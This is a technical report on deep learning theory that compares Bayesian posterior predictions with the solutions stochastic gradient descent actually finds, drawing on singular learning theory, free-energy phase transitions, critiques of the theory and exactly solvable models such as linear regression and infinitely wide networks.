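# Bayesian equilibrium and stochastic gradient descent: does the optimiser change which solution a neural network learns?

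## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It multiplies an input, such as the pixel values of an image, by some of the weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and repeats this over several layers to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well but can give different outputs on new inputs, so the examples alone do not determine what the network learns.

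Bayesian accounts calculate how probable each setting of the weights is, given the examples and an assumption made before seeing them, and predict that training will end in a probable one. The calculation ignores the route that training took. In accounts of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard family of training methods, the route also matters. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, call the relation between Bayesian sampling and SGD a long-standing open question in the theory of deep learning.

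Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, has theorems about which solutions perform well on new data. These theorems concern Bayesian inference, but as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes, genuine Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible in practice, so people use SGD. If the two procedures favour the same solutions, the theorems carry over to real networks; otherwise, they apply to a procedure that hardly anyone uses.

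### The loss and the SGD step

In this report, w is the list of the network's d weights, and n is the number of training examples. The loss L(w) is the average penalty for wrong outputs over these examples. The penalty could be, for instance, the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. With the squared difference, a loss of zero means that the network's output is correct on every training example.

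Gradient descent begins from randomly drawn weights, usually small Gaussian numbers, and lowers the loss by repeated small steps. The gradient ∇L(w) records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so each step goes the opposite way:

w_next = w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over all n examples is slow, so at every step SGD draws a random batch of m examples and uses their average gradient instead. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error, called the gradient noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on networks that generalise long after they have memorised their data, gives the mean of this noise as zero and its covariance as roughly (n − m)/(nm) times the covariance of the single-example gradients. This factor is close to 1/m for small batches and falls to zero,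 leaving no noise, when the batch contains the whole training set.

These ingredients specify the whole process. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nothing in it is hidden, since anyone can record every weight and gradient at every step. The outcome is still hard to predict because a very large number of weights interact nonlinearly.

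### Many perfect fits, and two senses of "solution"

Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, requiring the network's output for that input to equal the given answer. One equation in d weights normally reduces the dimension of the solution set by one, so n examples should leave a surface of dimension d − n. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that if the network has more weights than examples and a smooth activation function, the perfect fits generically (after an arbitrarily small change to the data, if one is needed) form a smooth surface of this dimension. At a typical point on the surface, the loss curves upward in n directions and has zero curvature in the other d − n. For a network with k outputs, the surface has dimension d − kn.

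The theorem allows the surface to be empty. Cooper rules this out for feedforward networks with a suitable activation function and a last hidden layer at least as wide as the number of examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states an expectation that perfect fits also exist in much narrower networks.

Different weights that fit the training data perfectly can still compute the same function. For example, two models might each have two weights and a single training example, input 1 with answer 6. The first model computes ax + c, so it fits whenever a + c = 6, and each point on that line gives a different function of x. The second computes u·max(0, vx), which is a network with one hidden unit. It fits whenever v is positive and uv = 6, and all the points on that curve give the same function, zero for negative x and 6x for positive x. Both models have one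 more weight than training examples (d − n = 1), but only the first has perfect fits that give different predictions for new inputs.

Real networks combine the two situations. They have the rescaling freedom of the second model at every hidden unit of that type, and swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that in a two-layer network with h more hidden units than the minimum needed for a perfect fit, the perfect fits include a connected union of flat pieces, each of dimension at least h.

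"Solution" can mean a setting of the weights or the input-output function those weights compute. Two optimisers may leave the weights at quite different settings without any difference in the network's behaviour. An account of training might also predict correctly how often each function is learned and still be wrong about where on the loss surface the weights end up.

### Prior and posterior

Bayesian inference takes no steps. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the weights that stands for what one assumes before seeing data, and reweights each setting by the probability it gave to the examples. If the loss is the average of minus the log probability per example, the result is the posterior:

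posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n L(w))

Because of the n in the exponent, small differences in loss matter more as data accumulate. Suppose two settings have equal prior density and their losses differ by 0.01. The worse setting has about 37% of the better one's posterior density with 100 examples, and about 1/22,000 of it with 1,000. A tempered posterior puts an extra factor β in the exponent, which strengthens or weakens the influence of the data.

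*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler definition of the posterior, for perfect fits. Weights are drawn at random from the prior, and any draw that gets a training example wrong is discarded. The posterior probability of a function is the fraction of the remaining draws that compute it. These draws all fit the training data equally well, so differences in probability between functions come entirely from the prior. A function is probable if a large share of the prior's weight settings compute it.

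Mingard and colleagues compare this probability with a second one, the probability that training produces a given function. They draw random starting weights, train the network until it classifies every training example correctly, and record which function it has learned, repeating this ten thousand to a million times. How often a function appears measures the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. For this comparison, a "function" is the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed test set, so two networks that differ only on other inputs count as the same function.

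### Equilibrium and motion

Physicists have a ready comparison. Thermostatics, the study of equilibrium, determines the state in which a body settles at a given temperature, and time does not appear in its equations. Thermodynamics, if one takes the word literally, also covers the motion: where heat flows, and how fast. Bayesian learning corresponds to thermostatics and SGD to thermodynamics. Loss takes the place of energy, and in *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) sample size corresponds to inverse temperature, so that more data means a colder system, one that keeps closer to low loss. (Gradient noise is a natural candidate for heat, though a contested one.)

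A finished training run might have reached equilibrium, like gas in a box, which soon retains no trace of how it got in. Or it might resemble window glass, which cooled too quickly to crystallise and keeps a non-equilibrium structure for centuries.

A loss with a single weight shows the difference. It has two valleys:

- Valley A, near w = −1, where L(w) = 0.01 + (w + 1)⁴.
- Valley B, near w = 1, where L(w) = (w − 1)².

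Valley B contains a perfect fit, with zero loss. The lowest loss in valley A is 0.01, but its bottom is much flatter. Between the valleys, the loss rises to a single smooth peak at height b above A's minimum, so the top of the barrier has a loss of 0.01 + b. When b = 1, the two formulas nearly meet at w = 0, where they give 1.01 and 1.

With no noise, b = 1 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent started at w = 1.5 multiplies its distance to B's floor by 0.8 at each step, leaving about 0.006 after twenty steps. Started at w = −0.5, it reduces its distance to A's floor from 0.5 to 0.45 on the first step. Progress then slows because the slope shrinks with the cube of the distance, and about 0.11 remains after a hundred steps. The run stays in whichever valley it starts in, because every step goes downhill and none is long enough to cross the barrier.

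With a uniform prior between −2 and 2, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) on that interval. It does not depend on a starting point, and once n is large it hardly depends on the height of the barrier, because almost none of the probability is on the slopes.

The noiseless runs and the posterior still differ after averaging over starting points. If the starting weight is drawn uniformly from the same interval, half of the noiseless runs end in valley A and half in valley B for every n, whereas the posterior's split between the valleys changes with n.

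### Four ways in which training could matter

On the two-valley loss, runs with different starting points can have different outcomes, even when the optimiser is deterministic.

The path is harder to isolate because, on a fixed loss without noise, the starting point and step size together determine all of it. But what a network learns first may constrain what it can easily learn next, and an experimenter can test this separately by changing the order of the training data. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) asks a version of this question about internal representations: does a model's training history leave a measurable trace in them even when its solution behaves like those of other models?

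The step size η can matter even without randomness. In a valley of curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the floor by |1 − ηh|. If h exceeds 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so a run with a large step size cannot settle in sharp valleys where a run with a smaller one could. Simon and colleagues describe a corresponding pattern in real networks trained on the full data set, where the largest curvature of the loss climbs during training and then hovers near 2/η.

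Gradient noise is the only one of the four that needs a random optimiser, and an experimenter can remove it by putting every example in the batch. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) reports doing this on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification benchmark. Without data augmentation, training with no randomness in the optimiser matched the accuracy of SGD with tuned settings. With a fixed tenfold expansion of the data set, it exceeded 95%, again matching SGD. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, studied training on images and language that passes over the data only once, and found that small batches gave no advantage beyond needing less computation. These results are good reasons to doubt that noise explains why networks generalise, at least in those settings. They don't rule out effects from the starting point, the path or the step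 size, and equal accuracy does not establish that two procedures found the same function.

### Three claims, and what would count against them

The first claim is that the posterior predicts the outcome of training. Mingard and colleagues defend it for functions, arguing that the posterior is the main determinant of what SGD finds and that the optimiser's settings make smaller differences. A function with a large share of the posterior that training almost never reaches would count against the claim, and so would a common outcome of training with a negligible share. Posterior probabilities of functions can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so predictions can correlate strongly with outcomes on a logarithmic scale and still be badly wrong about particular functions. Whoever makes the prediction should also fix the prior and any tempering beforehand, since adjusting them afterwards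 could hide many failures. The claim is weaker for weights. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which is sympathetic to the Bayesian theory, concedes that the parameters SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable under the posterior.

The second claim is that the details of SGD change the outcome. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimiser affects the qualitative properties of the learned solution as well as the speed of learning, and that designers should exploit this. Refuting the claim would require holding the architecture, the data and the distribution of starting weights fixed, varying the step size, batch size or optimiser, and finding the same distribution over functions each time. Finding the same test error would not be enough. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper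 on financial time series, argues that where the data carry little signal, the optimiser determines which near-optimal function a network learns, even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable. A difference in weights alone would not show that the optimiser changes the learned function, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

Both claims can be partly right. Hennick and De Baerdemacker propose that, near a given solution, the long-run distribution of SGD (if it has one) is a tempered posterior, adjusted for which weights SGD can reach. If they are right, much of the dispute is about how large that adjustment is.

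The third claim is that a slow sequence of near-equilibrium states describes the whole of training well enough. In Bayesian learning, the posterior shifts as examples are added, sometimes abruptly, from one kind of solution to another, whereas SGD learns by taking steps. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who works on applying Watanabe's theory to neural networks, told Filan that carrying the expected jumps over from Bayesian learning to SGD is "not a theoretically justified step at this point", and that one has to check it empirically.

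A network that stays with one kind of solution long after the posterior has moved to another would be evidence against the third claim. This happens with the two-valley loss. With enough examples, nearly all of the posterior lies in B, because only B fits perfectly, but a noiseless run that started in A is still in A. That run does not refute a weaker version of the claim, which says only that training stays close to equilibrium within its current valley. A run would refute the weaker version if its weights kept lagging behind the equilibrium of the valley they were in, so that faster and slower training passed through different states.

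## Learning as Bayesian equilibrium: free energy and phase transitions

On the two-valley loss, the posterior's split between A and B changes with the number of examples n. To find the split, one adds up the posterior over each valley. Physicists would call A and B phases, regions of weight space that each hold one kind of solution. The free energy of a phase is

F(phase) = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L(w)) dw

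where the integral runs over the phase. The integral is the phase's posterior mass before normalisation, so a lower free energy means a more probable phase. If one phase's free energy is lower by 3, that phase has e³, or about 20, times the posterior mass of the other. A phase can have a low free energy because its weights fit the data very well, or because a great many of its weights fit the data tolerably.

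### Watanabe's expansion

Let L₀ be the lowest loss in a phase, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights in that phase whose loss is within ε of L₀. As ε shrinks, V(ε) usually shrinks as a power of it:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry. In a one-dimensional valley with loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. The width of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If the tolerance ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the interval becomes 100 times narrower in the quadratic valley but only 10 times narrower in the quartic one. A low coefficient therefore means a flat, degenerate valley, in which many changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

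The coefficients of independent directions add up. In an example that Murfet gave Filan, a model with ten weights has a loss that is a sum of eight squares. Eight directions contribute 1/2 each and the two free directions contribute nothing, so λ = 4. If the loss curves upward in all d directions around a single best setting, λ = d/2. Statisticians call such models regular and all others singular. Neural networks are singular, and their coefficients can be far below d/2. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) distinguishes the coefficient of a whole model from the local coefficient around a particular setting of the weights. Comparing phases requires the local coefficient.

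The free energy follows from V(ε). Grouping the weights by their excess loss ε turns the integral over weights into an integral over ε:

∫ φ(w) exp(−n L(w)) dw = e^(−nL₀) ∫ e^(−nε) dV(ε) ≈ C e^(−nL₀) n^(−λ)

The factor e^(−nε) almost eliminates weights whose excess loss is much larger than 1/n. What remains is roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ n L₀ + λ log n + constant

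This outline skips two difficulties. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews how to deal with both.

The best weights can form a set with corners or crossings. Suppose a model multiplies its input by the product uv of two weights. If the correct multiplier is 6, the perfect fits form smooth curves and λ = 1/2. If it is 0, they form a cross made of the two axes u = 0 and v = 0, and no quadratic function approximates the excess loss where the axes meet. A theorem of Hironaka guarantees a change of variables after which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯, and the prior density is proportional to a product of powers with exponents h₁, h₂, …. The coefficient λ is then the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). In the cross, two variables tie for the smallest value, 1/2. A tie of m variables adds −(m − 1) log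 log n to the free energy.

The other difficulty is that the posterior depends on the training loss, which varies from one data set to another, whereas Watanabe defines λ from the expected loss on new data. He shows that, where the expected excess loss is K, n times the excess training loss differs from nK by about √(nK) times a random factor of bounded size. Most of the posterior lies where nK is around 1, so the randomness changes the free energy by only a bounded amount. The geometry of the expected loss can therefore govern learning from a finite data set.

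The theorem requires the expected loss to be an analytic function of the weights (one that a power series describes locally). Networks with the activation max(0, x) can violate this condition. The theorem also assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as n grows, and that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any other setting is at most a constant times K. The variance condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. It can fail if the model is singular and can't represent that distribution exactly, and the free energy then behaves differently.

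The advantage of degenerate solutions also depends on a prior that gives them nonzero density, as the usual Gaussian does. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that does not depend on how the model is parameterised, is zero at singular points, and Watanabe notes that it makes λ at least d/2.

λ is difficult to calculate by hand for most models, but researchers can estimate it by sampling. If V(ε) is a power of ε, the average of n(L − L₀) over the posterior is λ, apart from fluctuations in the training loss. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) introduced a similar average, of n times the training loss over a tempered posterior with β = 1/log n, and proved that it has the same leading terms as the free energy. For large networks, researchers use approximate samplers. Murfet told Filan that the estimates were relatively accurate for networks without nonlinearities, for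 which the true values are known, with up to a hundred million weights. For language models, he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size.

### The two valleys compared

In the two-valley loss, A has L₀ = 0.01 and λ = 1/4, and B has L₀ = 0 and λ = 1/2. Without the constants, their free energies are

F(A) = 0.01n + 0.25 log n

F(B) = 0.5 log n

They are equal when n = 25 log n, which gives n ≈ 120. Below that, A is more probable, although every weight in it fits worse than the best weight in B. With 25 examples, A's worse fit costs 0.25 and its greater width is worth 0.25 log 25, about 0.80. The cost of a worse fit grows in proportion to n, while the benefit of width grows only with log n, so B must overtake A eventually. (A second crossing, just above n = 1, is meaningless because the approximation needs larger n.)

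*Patterning* (2026), a paper on shaping what networks learn through their training data, uses Watanabe's term for this effect, "internal model selection". The paper describes Bayesian inference as favouring simpler solutions, with the local learning coefficient as the measure of simplicity. "Simple" here means only that many nearby weights do almost equally well. The function may or may not also be simple in a sense that a person would recognise.

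The constants matter little in this example, since including them only moves the crossing from 120 to 122. The posterior shares are as follows.

| Examples n | Share of the posterior in A |
|---|---|
| 25 | 64% |
| 120 | 50% |
| 250 | 25% |
| 500 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% |

A slightly different prior could remove the transition. If the prior were three times as dense around B as around A, B's free energy would fall by log 3, about 1.1. A's largest advantage, at n = 25, is only about 0.58, so B would have the lower free energy at every sample size. Murfet told Filan that, more generally, the unknown lower-order terms could prevent the expected transitions even in toy systems, so one has to check whether they occur.

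This calculation does not involve time. Here n is the size of the data set, and each n has its own posterior. Going from 100 examples to 500 means comparing two equilibria. An SGD run on 500 examples keeps n at 500 throughout, so a Bayesian phase transition at n = 120 does not by itself predict a sudden drop in loss at any particular training step.

### First-order and continuous transitions

The move from A to B is a first-order transition, like the boiling of water. Both phases exist separately on either side of the critical point, but A has the lower free energy before it and B after it. The table shows a gradual change because a single weight is a very small system. If the loss had a hundred weights and still only two valleys, one equal to 1 plus a sum of a hundred quartic terms and the other to a sum of a hundred squares, every term in the free-energy difference would be a hundred times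 larger. The crossing would stay at n = 122, but A's share would fall from about 99% to about 1% between n = 117 and n = 128.

The test loss also drops at the transition. Watanabe shows that the expected test loss of Bayesian predictions from n examples equals the expected increase in free energy when one more example is added. For a posterior within one phase, this is approximately L₀ + λ/n. In the hundred-weight example, it falls from about 1.20 to about 0.41. The free energy is continuous at the transition, but its first derivative with respect to n jumps.

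In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the favoured solution changes character without jumping to a distant point. An example is the loss (w² − c)², where c is a property of the task that an experimenter can vary. For positive c, there are two perfect fits, at w = √c and w = −√c. As c falls to 0, they merge into a single minimum at w = 0, where the loss is w⁴ and the learning coefficient is 1/4 instead of 1/2. For negative c, the only minimum is still at w = 0, but the loss there is c². The lowest loss is therefore c² for negative c and zero for positive c. Its first derivative with respect to c is continuous at c = 0, but its second derivative jumps from 2 to 0 as c becomes positive.

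### Mean-field theory: many neurons instead of many examples

A different Bayesian tradition, from statistical physics, lets the network grow with the data. Consider a two-layer network whose output is the average of N neurons' contributions, and hold the ratio α = n/N fixed as both numbers grow. With so many neurons, what matters is how their weights are distributed. If the prior draws each neuron's weights θ independently from φ(θ), the probability that N draws resemble a different distribution p is about exp(−N D(p‖φ)), where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from φ. The free energy per neuron is then the minimum over p of

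α L(p) + D(p‖φ)

where L(p) is the loss of a network with neurons distributed as p. The first term measures fit, and the second measures how unusual the neurons must be to achieve it.

At the minimum, each neuron behaves like an independent draw from p. But p depends on how an additional neuron changes the loss, which depends on the network's output, which in turn depends on p. One therefore guesses p, calculates the output, recalculates p, and repeats until p stops changing. Physicists call this a mean-field theory because each neuron responds only to the average effect of the others. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Mingard and colleagues (2025) derive a self-consistent theory of this type for the posterior of two-layer nonlinear networks. They train the networks with Langevin dynamics so that training approximately samples the posterior.

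With the factor 1/N in the output, individual weights move by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the network can learn features. The blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains that dividing the sum of contributions by √N instead produces a wide network whose weights each move by only about 1/√N in training. Such a network performs something close to linear regression on features fixed at random at the start.

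A phase in mean-field theory is a type of distribution over neurons. For example, no neuron might respond to a certain input pattern in one phase, while a definite fraction might in another. In the simplest case, with squared loss and few weights per neuron, the free energy above is a convex function of p with only one minimum, so p changes smoothly with α. Abrupt transitions can appear when the number of weights per neuron also grows, or when the network has more layers.

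The two traditions calculate free energies of the same kind of posterior in different limits. In Watanabe's limit, the loss trades off against λ log n, where λ is a rational number determined by the geometry of the loss near its minima. In the mean-field limit, it trades off against a term proportional to the number of neurons, whose coefficient is an integral over their distribution.

### Vaintrob's objection

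Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that they describe real networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory* (SLT is singular learning theory), he grants that the predictions become exact for any fixed network with enough data. But the theorems hold the number of weights fixed as n goes to infinity, and real networks have a great many weights. In the worst case, the data needed to guarantee the predictions grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights. He therefore calls appealing to the theorems "true but boring" for realistic models. Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often don't occur in practice, so this argument shows only that one shouldn't assume the theorems apply.

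He also objects that exact singularities are fragile, because an arbitrarily small change to the loss usually removes any that the architecture doesn't force. Suppose, for example, we add 0.01(w + 1)² to valley A's loss. Very close to the bottom, this term exceeds the quartic one, so A's exact learning coefficient becomes 1/2, the same as B's. The log n terms then cancel, and the formula without constants puts B ahead at every n. But direct integration still gives a transition at about n = 118, because until n reaches roughly 10,000, the posterior in A is too wide for the extra curvature to make much difference. The coefficient of the original quartic valley is wrong for the modified loss, but it predicts the transition far better than the exact coefficient does.

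That helps users of the theory, provided that small effects are much smaller than large ones. In Vaintrob's matrix example, they are not. Suppose a network must reproduce a matrix W as a product of two trainable matrices. The difficulty of the task depends on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches its input along different directions. If some of them are exactly zero, Watanabe's theory gives a definite learning coefficient. To use that coefficient in practice, one picks a cutoff, treats all singular values below it as zero, and requires n to be much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest singular value above the cutoff.

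In weight matrices from trained networks, however, most singular values roughly follow a power law, s_i = i^(−a), with a between about 0.3 and 0.5. If a = 0.5 and the cutoff comes after the hundredth value, n must be much larger than 100 for the first hundred values to count fully, and much smaller than 101 for the next one to count as zero. No n satisfies both conditions, and moving the cutoff does not help. As n grows, more singular values become large enough to matter, so no constant λ describes the matrix. Vaintrob reports that the theory gets even the power law in the free energy wrong here. He says he has left out much of the mathematics, and he allows that singular values outside the power law might dominate or that factorising a matrix might be a poor model of learning.

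Vaintrob gives two further cases. The first is modular addition, for which he cites a mean-field calculation where the leading term of the free energy comes from the distribution of neurons rather than from any singular point. The second, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, is a two-layer network with 128 hidden units that must output zero for every input. A commenter on that post points out that the argument relies on the learning coefficient growing with the width of the network, and that the coefficient does not grow in a linear network. With a single input, a linear network multiplies the input by a₁b₁ + … + a_h b_h, so requiring zero output imposes only one equation at any width. Vaintrob's second case therefore depends on the activation function, although he answers that only activations with unusually sparse power series behave like the linear one.

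### The defenders' reply

A defender of the theory, commenting under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, objected to calling it a theory of infinite data. Much of its mathematics concerns the difference between the expected loss and the loss on a finite data set, and Watanabe's textbooks contain examples where the predicted effects appear without enormous n. Every asymptotic expansion has lower-order terms that might be large, but physicists use such expansions with great success and rely on experiments to learn where they hold. Murfet told Filan that the theory agrees quite solidly with Bayesian phase transitions in toy models, but that its relevance to very large models remains unclear.

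A critic in the same thread answered that one can also estimate the lower-order terms or work out particular cases. The critic guessed that networks with many more weights than examples generalise correctly at sample sizes where the lower-order terms are still larger than the leading ones. The defender's only answer to this guess is the call for experiments. The defender's reply also does not rebut the matrix example, because better estimates of the constants cannot create a gap between singular values where none exists.

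*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite n. Vaintrob thinks the field's experimental measurements of free energy and related quantities are informative whether or not a singular point explains them. He also hopes that singularities might reappear in a smaller set of variables other than the weights.

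The two sides in this dispute disagree about what the posterior looks like, and either could be right about that while SGD does something else. The posterior might still predict which functions SGD learns even if Watanabe's expansion failed for every practical network. Mingard and colleagues, for instance, define a function's posterior probability without using a learning coefficient. And even if the expansion were perfect, a noiseless run that started in valley A would still stay there with 1,000 examples, when A holds 0.03% of the posterior.

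An experiment that compares a trained network only with its estimated learning coefficient therefore cannot show whether the expansion failed or SGD did not reach equilibrium. Separately sampling the same network's posterior would distinguish the two, if the network is small enough to sample reliably. The defender in the comment thread expects the posterior probabilities of regions to govern the statistics of SGD runs "to a significant degree", but says the work to show this remains to be done.

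## Solvable models where training and the posterior can be compared exactly

For a few simple models, one can analytically calculate both the posterior and the outcome of training, so a mismatch between them cannot come from a bad sampler or a poor estimate of the learning coefficient.

### Linear regression

One solvable case is a linear model with output w·x, more weights than training examples, and a standard Gaussian prior, which makes the weights independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If the starting weights are drawn from this prior and gradient descent runs on the squared loss until the fit is perfect, the final weights are an exact sample from the noise-free posterior, which is the prior restricted to perfect fits. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, credit this "sample-then-optimize" method to Matthews and colleagues,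 and *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces it to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010.

Suppose a linear model has two weights and is trained on one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. The perfect fits form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.3) has an initial output of 0.2, which is 1.8 too low. The gradient is a multiple of the input, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays at 0.8. Training adds 0.9 to each weight and ends at (1.4, 0.6).

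Under the prior, the sum and the difference of the weights are independent Gaussians. Learning that the sum is 2 therefore gives no information about the difference, which keeps its prior distribution (mean 0, variance 2). Training also sets the sum to 2 and leaves the difference as it was in the random start. The two procedures produce the same distribution over final weights, and so over functions too. With n examples, if X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y lists the targets, training ends at

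w_final = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

A version of the method for noisy targets adds a random draw of the noise to each target, then minimises the squared error (divided by the noise variance) plus the squared distance from the starting weights. If the noise variance is 1 and the draw is 0.3, the target in the example becomes 2.3 and the minimum is at (1.2, 0.4). *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that this optimisation is equivalent to a formula that turns a prior draw directly into a posterior draw.

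Gradient noise cannot change the noise-free result. The gradient on any batch is a combination of the inputs in that batch, so SGD can only move the weights in directions that the training inputs span. The component of w perpendicular to all the inputs keeps its starting value, and only one perfect fit has that value. If SGD reaches zero loss, it has found that fit, whatever the batch size, step size or order of the examples. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) note in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* that the same is true of SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step. Langevin dynamics would also change the perpendicular component, because its noise pushes the weights in every direction.

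Of the four ways training could matter, only the starting point has an effect here, and it supplies all of the posterior's spread. A single run goes to one point and stays there however long it lasts, so it never reaches equilibrium in the physicist's sense. The posterior matches the distribution of endpoints across a large collection of runs.

The agreement also requires a prior that matches the optimiser. Suppose the first weight has variance 4 instead of 1, both in the prior and in the random starts. The posterior mean is then (1.6, 0.4), because conditioning on the data shifts the weight with the larger variance more. Gradient descent still adds equal amounts to both weights, so its runs average (1, 1). Making the first weight's step size four times the second's restores exact agreement.

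### Infinitely wide networks

At random initialisation, a network's output is a sum of contributions from many hidden units. By the central limit theorem, the outputs on any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Such a distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process, and its kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs on inputs x and x′.

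If training changes only the last layer, the hidden units compute fixed random features and the output is linear in the trainable weights. This is linear regression again, and Lee and colleagues confirm that in the wide limit the trained networks are samples from the Gaussian-process posterior. Their mean prediction for a new input x is

K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

where K(X, X) is the matrix of covariances between the training inputs and K(x, X) is the row of covariances between x and each of them.

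Practitioners usually train every layer. With the 1/√width scaling, under which each weight barely moves, a wide network still behaves like a linear model, but its features are now the gradients of the output with respect to all the weights. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), plays the part of K. In the limit it is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Averaged over starts, the prediction of the fully trained network is

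Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

The last layer contributes exactly K to Θ, and the other layers add more, so the two formulas generally disagree. One example is a network with one hidden layer of max(0, ·) units and no biases, scaled so that K(x, x) = 1 for inputs of length 1. For two perpendicular inputs, K is 1/π, or about 0.32. Training the hidden layer raises Θ(x, x) to 2 but leaves Θ at 1/π for the perpendicular pair. If the only training example has target 1, the posterior mean for the perpendicular input is 0.32, whereas fully trained networks average 0.16.

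Lee and colleagues show that, in general, full training doesn't sample the posterior of any probabilistic model, including one with Θ as its prior kernel. They mention one possible exception, when K and Θ are proportional, as in a network with no nonlinearity and no biases.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) traces the problem to the starting outputs. In the linear approximation, all the randomness of the initial output comes through the last layer, yet every layer takes part in learning. In the two-weight example, the first weight can stand for the last layer, with a random start, and the second for movement in the earlier layers, which always starts at 0. If only the first weight is trainable, every run ends at (2, 0), which is also the posterior for a prior that fixes the second weight at 0. If both are trainable, a run from (0.5,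 0) ends at (1.25, 0.75). Over many runs the mean is (1, 1), which matches the posterior mean for a prior with two random weights, but the variance of each weight is only 1/4, compared with 1/2 in that posterior.

He and colleagues' correction adds the missing randomness by hand. Before training, they draw a second set of weights θ*, set its last-layer entries to zero, and add the function

δ(x) = ∇f(x)·θ*

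to the network's output, taking the gradient at the starting weights. Training leaves δ alone. Its covariance is Θ − K, so the combined starting output has covariance Θ, and in the wide limit the trained networks are exact samples from the posterior whose prior kernel is Θ. (In the two-weight example, the correction amounts to drawing the second weight's start at random as well.) For the perpendicular input, the correction leaves the mean at 0.16 and raises the variance from 0.92 to 1.95. The posterior of the original random network has mean 0.32 and variance 0.90. The correction therefore gives full training a Bayesian reading, but for a different prior from the one that the network's random weights define.

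The other way to obtain agreement is to change the optimiser. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes full-batch training of all layers with added white noise and weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. With small enough steps, this training converges to an equilibrium distribution, which becomes that of the Gaussian process with kernel K as the network widens. The same architecture can give either kernel's predictions, depending on whether training is noisy enough and long enough for the final weights not to depend on their initial values.

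In noiseless full training, the starting point is again the only one of the four factors that affects the result, because each run's final function depends partly on its initial one. Lee and colleagues prove that below a threshold step size, training stays within a distance of order 1/√width of the linear model's path. Once that approximation holds, gradient noise can't affect the final function, for the same reason as in linear regression. So changing the batch size, the data order or the step size (below the threshold) would not turn 0.16 into 0.32.

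### Diagonal linear networks

Both models so far are linear in their trainable weights, exactly or in the limit. A diagonal linear network is about the simplest model that is not. It computes β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, like ordinary linear regression, but each effective weight β_i is a difference of squares:

β_i = u_i² − v_i²

Training adjusts u and v. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues start every u_i and v_i at the same value α, so all the effective weights start at zero. They then follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps.

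When an error makes u_i grow by some small percentage, it makes v_i shrink by the same percentage, so the product u_i v_i remains α². With one training example, this means that the effective weights always have the form

β_i = 2α² sinh(ν x_i)

where ν is a single number that changes until the output is correct. If α is large, a small ν is enough. The function sinh is nearly linear there, so β is proportional to the input. That is the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If α is small, ν must become large. Since sinh grows exponentially, the weight on the largest input outgrows all the others. The result approaches the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

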